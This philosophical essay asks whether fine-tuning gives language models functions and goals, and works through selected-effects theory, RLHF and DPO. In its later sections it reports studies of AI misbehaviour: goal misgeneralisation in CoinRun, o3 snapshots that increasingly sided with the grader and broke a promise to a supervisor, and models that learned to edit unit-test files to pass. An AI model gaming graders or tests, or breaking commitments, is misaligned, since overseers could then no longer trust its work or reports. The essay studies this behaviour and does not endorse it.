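Nothing special happens at any particular step. A becomes the more likely answer at the seventh step, but that depends on its starting probability. If it had started at 0.45, A would have got there much sooner, with less reinforcement from the grader. If a disposition gets its function from past success, it seems natural to say that it has more of a function at the tenth step than at the first.

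The measure is crude because it counts only increases in probability, while a selected-effects function can also come from preventing a fall. Coelho Mollo and Millière state their own condition in terms of what *persists* through further training. Suppose A had a probability of 0.9 both before and after tuning. The table's method would attribute none of that probability to the rewards. But if other parts of the tuning would have lowered it to 0.4 without those rewards, then the rewards account for more than half of A's present strength. Testing this would require running the tuning again without the relevant rewards and comparing the two networks.

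A third answer is that one successful step is enough. This agrees with the claim about brief learning histories, and it is compatible with function coming in degrees if the first step gives very little of it. Taken alone, though, it is too permissive. Suppose the first rewarded answer is true, polite, 80 words long and begins with "Certainly". The program makes all four features a little more likely, so a single reward can't separate truth from length. Thousands of rewards can separate them if some true answers are short and some long ones are false.

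A longer history matters because more examples give training more chances to favour one effect over others that happened to accompany it, not because training must reach a set number of steps. Ten thousand rewards for nearly identical answers might do less to single out one effect than a few hundred rewards for varied answers.

I lean towards treating function as a matter of degree over either alternative, though this has a drawback. Philosophers use the idea of function partly to distinguish a part that malfunctions from one that has no function, and it sounds strange to say that a part is 12 per cent supposed to do something. But many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. People can tell a river from a trickle, for example, without agreeing on a width. A disposition clearly has a function if it owes almost all of its strength to past success, and clearly has none if it owes nothing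 to past success. After a single step of training, there may be no good answer.

Grindrod objected that it would be odd for a marginal procedure to determine whether a model has a standard at all. If standards can be weak or strong, the procedure could make only a marginal difference, which is easier to believe. But this gives much less support to the claim that a lightly tuned model is trying to tell the truth.

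### How short tuning is

Early chatbots had short fine-tuning histories compared with their pre-training. For the largest version of InstructGPT, OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the network produced 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, with eight updates to the weights per batch, or about 4,000 updates in all. Supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), and reinforcement learning took 60. Together they used less than 2 per cent as much computing as pre-training GPT-3, which took 3,640. Tuning can be even shorter. In 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities made a competent assistant, LIMA, by supervised training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

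"Marginal" was a fair description of the size of these procedures, but they may still have been long enough to select something. Four thousand updates is far more than the ten steps in the table, though far fewer than the tens of thousands that went into GPT-3, each covering millions of tokens. The selected-effects account depends on how much of a particular disposition the tuning explains. A run that takes 2 per cent of the computing could explain nearly all of a model's habit of declining to help with a bomb and almost none of its grammar.

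The share has since grown a lot for models that learn to reason. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the computing budget for everything after pre-training had exceeded 10 per cent of the pre-training budget for its V3.2 models. These figures aren't directly comparable, and computing power is an imperfect measure of a learning history. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate long answers, and may give only one reward for each. The same amount of computing can therefore provide far less feedback than in next-token training, which corrects the network on every token.

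A conclusion about InstructGPT's 500 rounds doesn't carry over to a model whose reinforcement learning was about as large as its pre-training. The objection that tuning is marginal is wrong about the amount of tuning such a model received, and probably also about its effect on ability, since long reinforcement learning is a large part of why reasoning models are good at mathematics and code.

### When the old training and the new disagree

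A network can have two long training histories that favour different answers. Many people have written online that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a base model predicts well when it continues a typical discussion of knuckles with this claim. Tuning for truth penalises the same claim. If the tuned model still makes it, the model has succeeded relative to its pretraining but failed relative to its tuning.

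Biologists face a similar problem with organs that have outlived their use. The simplest selected-effects account considers only why a trait originally spread. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that this could assign functions to the wings of ostriches and the eyes of some cavefish, which most people would say have lost them. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 solution, now known as the modern-history view, was that functions are effects "that explain the recent maintenance of the trait under natural selection". An ostrich's wings may have spread because they helped its ancestors fly, but flight doesn't explain why ostriches have kept them recently. Godfrey-Smith also suggested that behaviours learned by trial and error could have functions, so his proposal might apply to a neural network.

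For a tuned model, the modern-history view clearly favours the tuning. "Recent" is better measured by counting back through episodes of selection than by the calendar. Otherwise, a model used for two years with its weights frozen would gradually lose its functions while doing exactly what it did on the first day. Counted by episodes, the tuning comes last, however short it was. If truthful answers are common in the tuned model because the tuning rewarded them, then they were recently selected for being true, and the much longer earlier history of prediction doesn't override that.

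But on this view, the tuning doesn't determine what every part of the network is for. A disposition that the tuning neither changed nor protected was last selected in pre-training, if pre-training counts as selection at all. Developers may also design the tuning to protect old habits. OpenAI mixed some next-token training into the reinforcement stage of its main InstructGPT models, so prediction was part of their recent history too. The more common method, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, keeps the old behaviour close to what it was whether or not that behaviour predicts text well. It therefore preserves the results of the earlier training without selecting again for prediction.

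McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, recommend a "teleological approach", in which researchers work out what problem a system developed to solve and use that to predict its mistakes. They set instruction tuning aside because the training in autoregression, or predicting each token from the ones before, is much longer. They conjecture that this longer phase therefore plays the greater part in shaping the models. They compare this to human back pain, which people get because they walk upright on a modified version of a mammalian body that evolved for life on four legs.

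They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks, most of which had nothing to do with how likely a piece of text is. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. In reversing a list of words, it got 97 per cent right when the answer was a likely sequence and 53 per cent when it wasn't. The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin correctly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for an unusual form.

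In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason by reinforcement learning. This made it a good test of whether tuning could erase the effects of training a model to predict text. o1 did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare tasks. The earlier models had been much worse at making acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, whereas o1 scored 99.9 per cent on the second letters and 100 per cent on the first.

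The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference. o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. Some of the gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder tests. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was considerably better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. With likely messages, it handled a cipher shift of 13 places, which is common online, about as well as a shift of 12. With unlikely messages, it did better with 13.

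These models are old now, and the pattern may be weaker in their successors. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a way of having a model work out a written strategy for a task. Its tests include ciphers with different shifts, on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's o3-mini. The strategies helped most with the less common shifts, perhaps because they spelled out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 10, however, Llama improved noticeably while GPT-4o got worse. Even so, better instructions evidently remove some of the weakness on rare tasks without any change to the weights.

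The "embers" don't establish that a tuned model still has prediction as its real goal, because leaning towards likely text is as much a sign of imperfect decoding as of a goal of prediction. Suppose a network has partly decoded a word and is left with two candidates. The letters favour the rarer word by 3 to 1, but the other word is ten times as common in English. Together, these favour the common word by 10 to 3. A decoder whose only aim was to get the message right would also choose the common word, and so would be wrong more often when the message was unusual.

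The back pain comparison supports the same conclusion. Back pain in humans is good evidence that the spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, but it doesn't show that the human spine is still for walking on all fours. Similarly, if long pre-training leaves traces in a tuned model's mistakes, then pre-training helps to explain the model, which is what McCoy and colleagues set out to show. But it doesn't determine which answers count as mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues turned to o1, they wrote that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has been through. That is compatible with the most recent kind setting the standard for correct answers, even where an earlier kind shaped most of the system.

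## Which effect the tuning selected for

Even if the most recent training sets the standard for a tuned model's answers, it can be unclear what that standard is. Preference tuning that makes true answers more common also tends to favour answers that people believe and answers that a reward model scores highly. When a model gives a false answer that nearly everyone accepts, it has failed if the tuning selected for truth, but it has done what the tuning favoured if the tuning selected for approval.

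### Flies, food and dark specks

Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with the frog, which snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet. When its ancestors snapped successfully, they caught a fly, got some food and hit a small dark moving thing. It is unclear whether natural selection favoured the response for catching flies, for getting food or for hitting dark specks. If it was for hitting dark specks, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. The indeterminacy problem is that a single history of selection seems to fit several functions. This matters a lot to the selected-effects account, which is supposed to explain how a trait can go wrong.

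For Shea, a disposition's function is the effect that causally explains why the disposition persisted. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this to frogs. Frogs kept snapping at little black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects, not because they were small and black. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frogs snapped at 100 dark specks, of which 90 were flies and 10 were grit. Only the flies fed the frogs and so helped the habit survive. The grit was just as dark, so darkness can't explain why some snaps helped and others didn't.

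This rules out dark specks but leaves both flies and food as candidates, and Williams doesn't try to separate them. To choose between them, we have to consider cases that seldom or never came up. A frog would have benefited from snapping at a nutritious beetle but not at a fly with no food value, so food seems the better answer.

Another approach interprets a signal by looking at whatever uses it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers each response would help the listener survive. This approach also favours food in the frog's case, since shooting out the tongue is useful when there is something to eat. It helps less with a tuned network. The later layers use an internal state to produce an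 answer, but whether that answer was appropriate depends on whether we count truth or reward as the benefit.

### A hundred comparisons

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They try to pick the true answer and succeed 90 times. Each choice leads to one update, which makes the chosen answer more probable. The raters' approval therefore explains all 100 updates, while truth can explain at most 90.

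The reasoning that worked for the frog suggests that the function is to win approval. The ten mouthfuls of grit did nothing to preserve the frog's habit of snapping, but the ten false answers led to updates just as the true ones did. Approval was present every time the training reinforced an answer, so it seems to play the role that food played for the frog.

A small calculation shows how this could affect a network. Suppose the network can register whether an answer is true and whether raters believe it, and the raters always choose the answer they believe. The weights $w_T$ and $w_B$ measure how strongly truth and belief push the network towards an answer. Training on the comparisons adjusts them to increase

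$$P(\text{preferred answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_T d_T + w_B d_B)}}$$

Here $d_T$ is 1 if the preferred answer is the true one and −1 if it is the false one, and $d_B$ is always 1. If both weights start at zero, the first pass through the data raises $w_B$ in proportion to 100 and $w_T$ in proportion to 90 − 10, or 80, so $w_T$ grows nearly as much as $w_B$. With many more passes, $w_T$ settles near 1.1 (half the natural logarithm of 9), while $w_B$ keeps growing because raters believe the preferred answer in every comparison. Where truth and belief conflict, the network increasingly prefers the false answer that raters believe. A network that could detect only truth would instead end up preferring the true answer 90 per cent of the time.

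But approval's lead in the count doesn't settle what the function is. Everything that natural selection favours contributes to survival or reproduction, yet we say that hearts are for pumping blood, because that is how they contributed. Approval could be more like survival than like pumping. The training procedure makes it a condition of every update, so it would lead the count whatever the raters liked about the answers.

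Counting also favours the last effect before the weights changed. In many tuning runs, a reward model scores the network's answers in place of the raters. If it gives a high score to an answer that the raters would have rejected, the training program still reinforces that answer. The score then explains updates that the raters' approval doesn't, so by counting alone the function would be to get a high score from this particular reward model.

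A better test is to ask what the raters' approval depended on. Some raters look things up. If the facts had been different, their sources would have been different too, and they would have preferred other answers, so truth helps to explain their approval and the updates it produced. Other raters skim and choose whichever answer sounds more confident. They might also pick the true answer 90 times in 100, if the true answers in the batch happened to be the confident ones, but they would have chosen the same answers if the facts had been different.

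What the tuning favoured also depends on whether the ten mistakes have a pattern. If careful raters clicked the wrong button ten times by accident, there is no pattern, and truth remains the best explanation. If all ten come from a shared misconception, such as the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, the network can learn a pattern that is explained by what people believe rather than by what is true. The same total of 90 is therefore compatible with different functions. A network could even have two functions, answering truthfully about capitals and repeating what people believe about knuckles.

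### Whether the tuning reaches past the raters

Some writers doubt that tuning introduces a new target. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that training is about predicting tokens "from start to finish", and that human feedback at most helps determine which completion is correct. Shanahan takes a similar view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country loves and the other half hates. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with praise or with an insult. After tuning with raters who favour neutrality, it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks users are still asking the model which words are likely to come next, but now want likely words that raters would approve of.

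That exception matters because, if approval helps determine which words the model produces, likelihood is no longer the only standard that shaped the model. The fact that the model still produces tokens doesn't show that producing them is its goal. A frog's strike is always a movement of muscle, but nobody thinks the strike is for moving muscle.

Shanahan also points out that a tuned model is equivalent to a base model trained on extra text written by raters and users, with enough of it to outweigh the answers they disliked. Shanahan thinks the finished model matters more than the process that produced it, but on the selected-effects account the process matters a lot, as in the case of Lucky Pre-Training.

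Williams argues that pre-training and preference tuning give a model different tasks, because they reinforce its outputs for different reasons. The next-token loss doesn't depend on truth, but RLHF can penalize an answer for being false. To show the difference, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word, since most people would still write "Warsaw".

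The example is also a problem for Williams's own view that tuning selects against inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate. Raters who had missed the news would keep approving "Warsaw", so the true answer can differ from what raters believe as well as from what the statistics of text favor. Williams's claim is therefore true only to the extent that raters' judgments depend on the facts.

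The experiment that Williams proposes also would not show whether the tuning selected for truth or approval. A researcher would adjust a model's internal states to match either the actual relations between countries and capitals or the patterns in which people mention them. These differ because writers often pair Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, which are not the capitals. The researcher would then see which adjustment improved the model's performance more, but would first have to decide what counts as good performance. Williams makes this point about an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed two models' internal states away from a city's actual location and found that the models got worse at naming its country. Both were base models, so on Williams's view the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true.

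*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more sceptical. It holds that a base model's internal features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgments of outputs. This is very plausible where raters share a misconception, but less convincing where they check the facts, because their beliefs are then a step in a chain that starts with the facts. Similarly, food keeps a frog alive partly by raising its blood sugar, but this is a poor reason to say that the frog snaps to raise its blood sugar and not to get food. The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand it, without having states directed at the world, so its conclusion is not a judgment about ability.

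Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but asks "selection against what?" A frog has states about flies and goes hungry when those states are wrong. A language model has no such stake in being right, because raters compare its text with what they believe and the network receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's link to the world is borrowed from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide the training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

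A standard borrowed from a trainer can still give a learner's behaviour a function, though. A sniffer dog's alert plausibly has the function of indicating explosives, even though explosives neither feed the dog nor threaten it during training. The dog gets a treat because a handler knows where the sample is. Cojocariu could reply that the dog at least smells the explosive, whereas the network has only ever received text. That difference is important, but it concerns what the network can detect, and training can favour an outcome that the learner cannot detect directly. A borrowed standard can also go wrong if, for example, the handler always leans slightly towards the suitcase containing the sample, because the dog can then earn every treat by watching the handler.

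Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words changes as they get used to low gravity and life indoors, but the model, trained on text from Earth, still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. This would be terrible advice, but to call it a mistake we need a standard that it fails to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already made the general point in an early version of their paper that a function doesn't require accuracy. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but the reaction still has the function of detecting predators. A tuned network could likewise have the function of answering truthfully even if it often fails to do so.

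This answers anyone who infers from a model's errors that it has no such function, but it doesn't help identify the function. The ten false answers are failures if the function is truth and successes if it is approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière are not much troubled by this sort of uncertainty, because they consider worries about whether content is fully determinate misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Their view is harder to accept for a chatbot than for a frog. A biologist loses little by leaving open whether frogs hunt flies or food, but which function a chatbot has affects what we should expect it to say when its users can't tell a true answer from a false one.

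### Moving the coin

An experiment can separate two targets that always coincided in training. In the video game CoinRun, a program was trained with a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that when they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but directs its competence at something other than what training rewarded.

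On Shea's account, the training selected for getting coins, not for running to the right. The program was rewarded for getting coins, so getting coins explains why the habit of running right persisted. A program that runs past the coin resembles a frog that swallows a pellet. The experiment revealed which cue the program had come to follow, but not which effect had preserved the habit, since that depends on the program's training history. The result is still useful to a selected-effects theorist, who needs to know what the disposition is before explaining why it persisted.

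*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. A model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of realistic documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers, describing a world in which the grader preferred one style of code and some other party preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared the code the two copies wrote.

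The swap is necessary because a model might infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learned only that the grader likes a certain style, it might use that style because it assumed users liked it too. The documents also never showed an AI system acting on anyone's preferences, so the model had no such behaviour to copy. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of putting them in the prompt, where a capable model might doubt them or recognise a test.

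They first tried the method on three models that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please the grader used one style of code 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when users preferred it and the grader didn't. The method usually identified the right party for the other two models as well, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

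The researchers then tested four snapshots from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model sided more and more with the grader against each of the other parties. The model's behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests that it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described. The shift towards the grader was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

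The most striking results came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
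|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

Redwood Research supplied two models for a further test. It had trained them by rewarding code that passed unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one feature of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. The increase was smaller in Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

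These results give a better reason than the count of 100 comparisons for saying that a training run selected for approval. Approval won that count only because every update required it. The late o3 snapshot, however, seems to have a disposition that uses information about the grader. If this disposition persisted because matching the grader's preferences earned rewards on many different tasks, then matching them is a specific effect of the disposition, as pumping is of a heart. The swapped documents show that the disposition exists, and its growth during the run suggests that training strengthened it, but explaining why it persisted also requires the history of rewards.

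The evidence for growth comes from a single run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later snapshots being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that adequately accounted for the rise. But they can't rule out that the extra training also changed the models in other ways. They also didn't study a model that raters had tuned for truthfulness. To test one, researchers could train two copies on opposite accounts of what the raters accept about some factual matter, while keeping the evidence about the facts the same. The model would be tracking approval if its answers followed what the raters were said to accept, and something closer to truth if they stayed with the evidence.

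### Programs as graders

For code and mathematics, developers can replace the raters with a program. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, whether or not people find it convincing. This removes "answers that raters believe" from the candidates. It also weakens Cojocariu's objection for these subjects, because whether a program runs is a fact about what a computer does, and the reward can depend directly on that fact.

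But checkers differ in how much they check. Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises prime numbers, and the unit tests run it on 2, 7, 9 and 10. A program that accepts only 2 and 7 passes all four tests and gets the same reward as a correct program. Similarly, a checker that looks only at the final answer to a sum will reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Adding tests makes it harder for an incorrect program to pass, but someone still has to choose them. Even a perfect proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement someone gave it expresses the question they had in mind.

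If a checker never made a mistake, all 100 updates in the earlier example would go to correct answers. The count would then be the same for correctness and acceptance, but the causal test would favour correctness, since the checker accepted each answer because it was correct. This is about the strongest possible case for saying that training selected for right answers. Yet the network might still have learned to work out what the checker accepts, which would have earned the same rewards in training. Only a case where correctness and acceptance differ could show which it had learned, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

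Redwood's models could edit the tests so that code that didn't work would pass and earn a reward. Rewards earned this way can't have selected for working code, even though the grader was a program rather than a person whose beliefs the models could flatter.

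## From the function of a part to the goal of a system

A network's habit, like a heart, can have a function without a goal. For example, a habit of editing test files could have the function of earning reward in a network that has no goals. Anyone who thinks that fine-tuning gave a network a new goal therefore has to explain what kind of history gives a whole system a goal. Butlin's answer starts from an older theory of what makes behaviour an action.

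### Learning to act

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output is an action when three conditions hold:

- some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of the environment;
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state;
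- it learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and if the bird pecks at one and likes it, a connection forms between that state and pecking. If the state had occurred when gravel was in view instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection wouldn't have formed. Dretske was willing to say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that its pecking is an action.

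Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or a designer. Part of the answer is that plants and simple gadgets would otherwise count as agents. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and switches on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a wild flower, changes colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season. Butlin admits this doesn't fully justify the requirement, but accepts it in order to concentrate on another problem.

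Dretske's conditions also fit AlexNet, an image classifier. Its training connects certain patterns of activity to the answer "panda" because they occur when it is shown pictures of pandas. Labelling a panda would then count as an action, which is a problem if, as Butlin thinks, AlexNet has no goal.

We could accept the result and call AlexNet an agent, but then tuning would make little difference. A base model also learns to produce certain words when it is in states that correlate with features of a text, so it would already be an agent before tuning.

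### Effects on later inputs

Butlin's amendment requires an agent to learn to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. On this account, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over an episode, such as a whole game. All and only agents in this sense have goals.

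AlexNet fails because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet couldn't learn to use that effect, because training compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture.

Q-learning passes. In 2015 a system called DQN used it to play Atari games at a human level, with the score as its reward. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move by some fraction of

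$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best-looking action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a game starts in a room with two doors. The right-hand door gives 1 point and ends the game. The left-hand door gives nothing and leads to a corridor, where opening a chest gives 10 points. All estimates start at zero, each shift is half the error, and there is no discount. The first time the system goes left, its estimate for going left stays at 0 because its estimate for opening the chest is still 0. It then opens the chest, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it goes left, the error is 0 + 5 − 0, so the estimate for going left rises to 2.5. The estimate for going right can never exceed 1. The system now prefers going left, even though that move earns no points itself,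 because it leads to the chest.

Monte Carlo control reaches the same preference more crudely. The system plays many games with a fixed way of choosing and averages the reward that followed each move in each situation. Then it shifts towards the moves with higher averages and repeats. If it opens the chest in 60 per cent of the games in which it goes left, its average for that move is 6 points, against 1 for going right. It never has to represent that the left-hand door leads to a corridor. Butlin still accepts it as an agent, because where a move leads affects the total reward that follows, and that total affects what the system learns.

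Systems that solve multi-armed bandit problems generally fail this test. In these problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), the learner faces several machines, each with its own unknown odds, and has to find the one that pays best. It may learn very efficiently, but pulling an arm doesn't change the situation it faces next, so there are no later inputs to exploit.

Butlin's remaining two cases concern history. Engineers often stop training a system once it is good enough and then use it with its weights frozen. Butlin still counts the frozen system as an agent because of what caused its outputs: it goes left because it learned that going left brings reward. If agents had to be able to learn, the system would stop being an agent once its weights were frozen. The difference matters for chatbots, which companies usually deploy with fixed weights.

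The other case is a network that mimics the Q-learner. We could write down the best move in every situation ("start: go left; corridor: open the chest") and train a new network on the list by supervised learning. This network would play exactly as the Q-learner does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training would have worked just as well if the list had told it to go right.

The amendment also explains the difference between functions and goals. A feature has a function if it persisted because of its effects. A system has a goal only if the feedback that shaped it included the next input as well as the reward, and its learning used the relation between the two. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode. A network can therefore undergo selection without acquiring a goal. For example, the earlier toy network that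 chose between answers A and B is a bandit learner, so reinforcement could give its disposition to answer A a function but, on Butlin's account, could not give the network a goal.

### Whether a reply is one action or many

Supervised fine-tuning fails Butlin's condition for much the same reasons as AlexNet. The network's next input contains the token from the written answer, whatever token the network predicts.

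When a language model processes a text, its computation at later positions draws on internal states from earlier ones, so a training correction at the tenth token also adjusts what the network computes at the third. Training can therefore favour an internal state because it is useful later in the text. If this counts as selection, the state may have a function. But Butlin's condition concerns the effects of a system's outputs, and here only the internal states have later effects.

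Reinforcement learning on single replies is harder to classify, because researchers describe it in two ways. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning reduces to a bandit problem if actions have no effect on the next state. Earlier work on machine translation used this by treating a whole translated sentence as one action. A chatbot's reply can also be treated as one action, because the next prompt doesn't depend on the previous exchange or its reward. In the other description, each token is an action that changes the next input, and the reply is an episode with its reward at the end.

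On the first description, tuning on single replies gives the network no goal, and on the second it does. Yet for the simplest algorithm, the two descriptions produce exactly the same change to the weights. If $\pi$ is the probability the network gives, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the reply, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $r$ the reward, then

$$r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t r\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

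The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. On the left side, the reward applies to the reply as a whole, and on the right side, the full reward applies to every token in it. The two sides are equal because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a network has to multiply 17 by 24. Half the time it begins with some working, and then gets the answer right 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it guesses at once, and is right 30 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1, and the working itself earns nothing. Treating the opening as a move of its own, the average step in the log-odds of starting with working is

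$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.125$$

If we instead treat each complete reply as one arm of a bandit, the average over all replies is also 0.125. Under either description, the network learns to start with working because of what the working makes possible.

The token description closely resembles Monte Carlo control. Both credit each move with the total reward that followed, and neither needs a model of where the moves lead. But Monte Carlo control stores averages, while language model training adjusts the weights directly. Some versions of RLHF are closer to Q-learning, because they also train an estimate of the reward to expect from each point in a reply. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls standard RLHF "an interesting contradiction" because the reward model scores whole replies, as in a bandit problem, but the training works on individual tokens.

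Butlin's 2022 paper can support either description. Butlin considers a translation program that compares several complete sentences before choosing one, and denies that the program is an agent because its outputs are "whole sentences" that it doesn't select for their effects on later inputs. But in discussing base models, Butlin treats single words as outputs and notes that each word becomes part of the next input. Butlin says that such a system could produce words for the sake of later words only if its outputs had affected its inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. RLHF meets both conditions if each token counts as an output.

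*Back to Basics* (2024) reduces RLHF to a bandit problem partly because text is a very predictable environment, in which the next state is always the old text plus the new token. But a predictable environment can't be enough to remove a learner's goal. The game with two doors is just as predictable, and we could describe it as a bandit problem in which each route is an arm. If that redescription took away the Q-learner's goal, few learners in predictable environments would have one.

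There is also a reason besides convenience to prefer the token description. The network takes in a text and puts out probabilities for one token, so no single output is the reply. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) similarly argues that the sentence-level description doesn't capture how language models produce text. By contrast, a network that chose between a hundred ready-made replies would be a bandit learner on any description.

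Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, so they would not expect the question to have a single answer. This fits the case well, but it is awkward for Butlin, whose account is meant to find non-arbitrary standards of success. If a network has a goal only relative to a way of dividing its output, we need a reason to favour one division. How the network works gives us one, but the distinction it supports is slight. A network that answers "yes" or "no" in a single token would have no goal, while one that learned to write "yes, because" might.

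Even on the token description, the goal doesn't extend past the end of the reply. Suppose a user asks for travel advice without naming a budget. Asking about the budget might lead to much better advice in the next turn, but if training scores each reply separately, that later improvement doesn't raise the question's score. The network will learn to ask only if the raters like such questions in themselves.

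### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation is a hard case because training on stored pairs of answers doesn't look like an episode. Its inventors derived the method as a solution to a bandit problem in which each whole response is one arm.

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again at the level of tokens and find that it can, to some extent, assign credit to individual tokens. If both answers begin with the same 20 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel in the formula, so training depends on the tokens that follow. A token's effect on later tokens can also influence training. In the multiplication example, suppose each pair contains one answer with working and one guess, and the judges choose the correct answer, or toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. The answer with working will win about 75 per cent of the time, so DPO will favour starting with working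 because it more often leads to a correct answer.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove something that sounds much stronger. Under their assumptions, a language model is always an ideal solution to *some* reinforcement learning problem. Its probabilities satisfy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

where $Q$ is the total future reward to expect after token $a$, $V$ is a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Whatever scores a network gives to the possible next tokens, we can read them as values of $Q$ and then work backwards to a reward that would make them correct. The authors use this to explain DPO, for which it is helpful. But it applies equally to a base model that has never received a reward, so it can't be evidence that a network has a goal.

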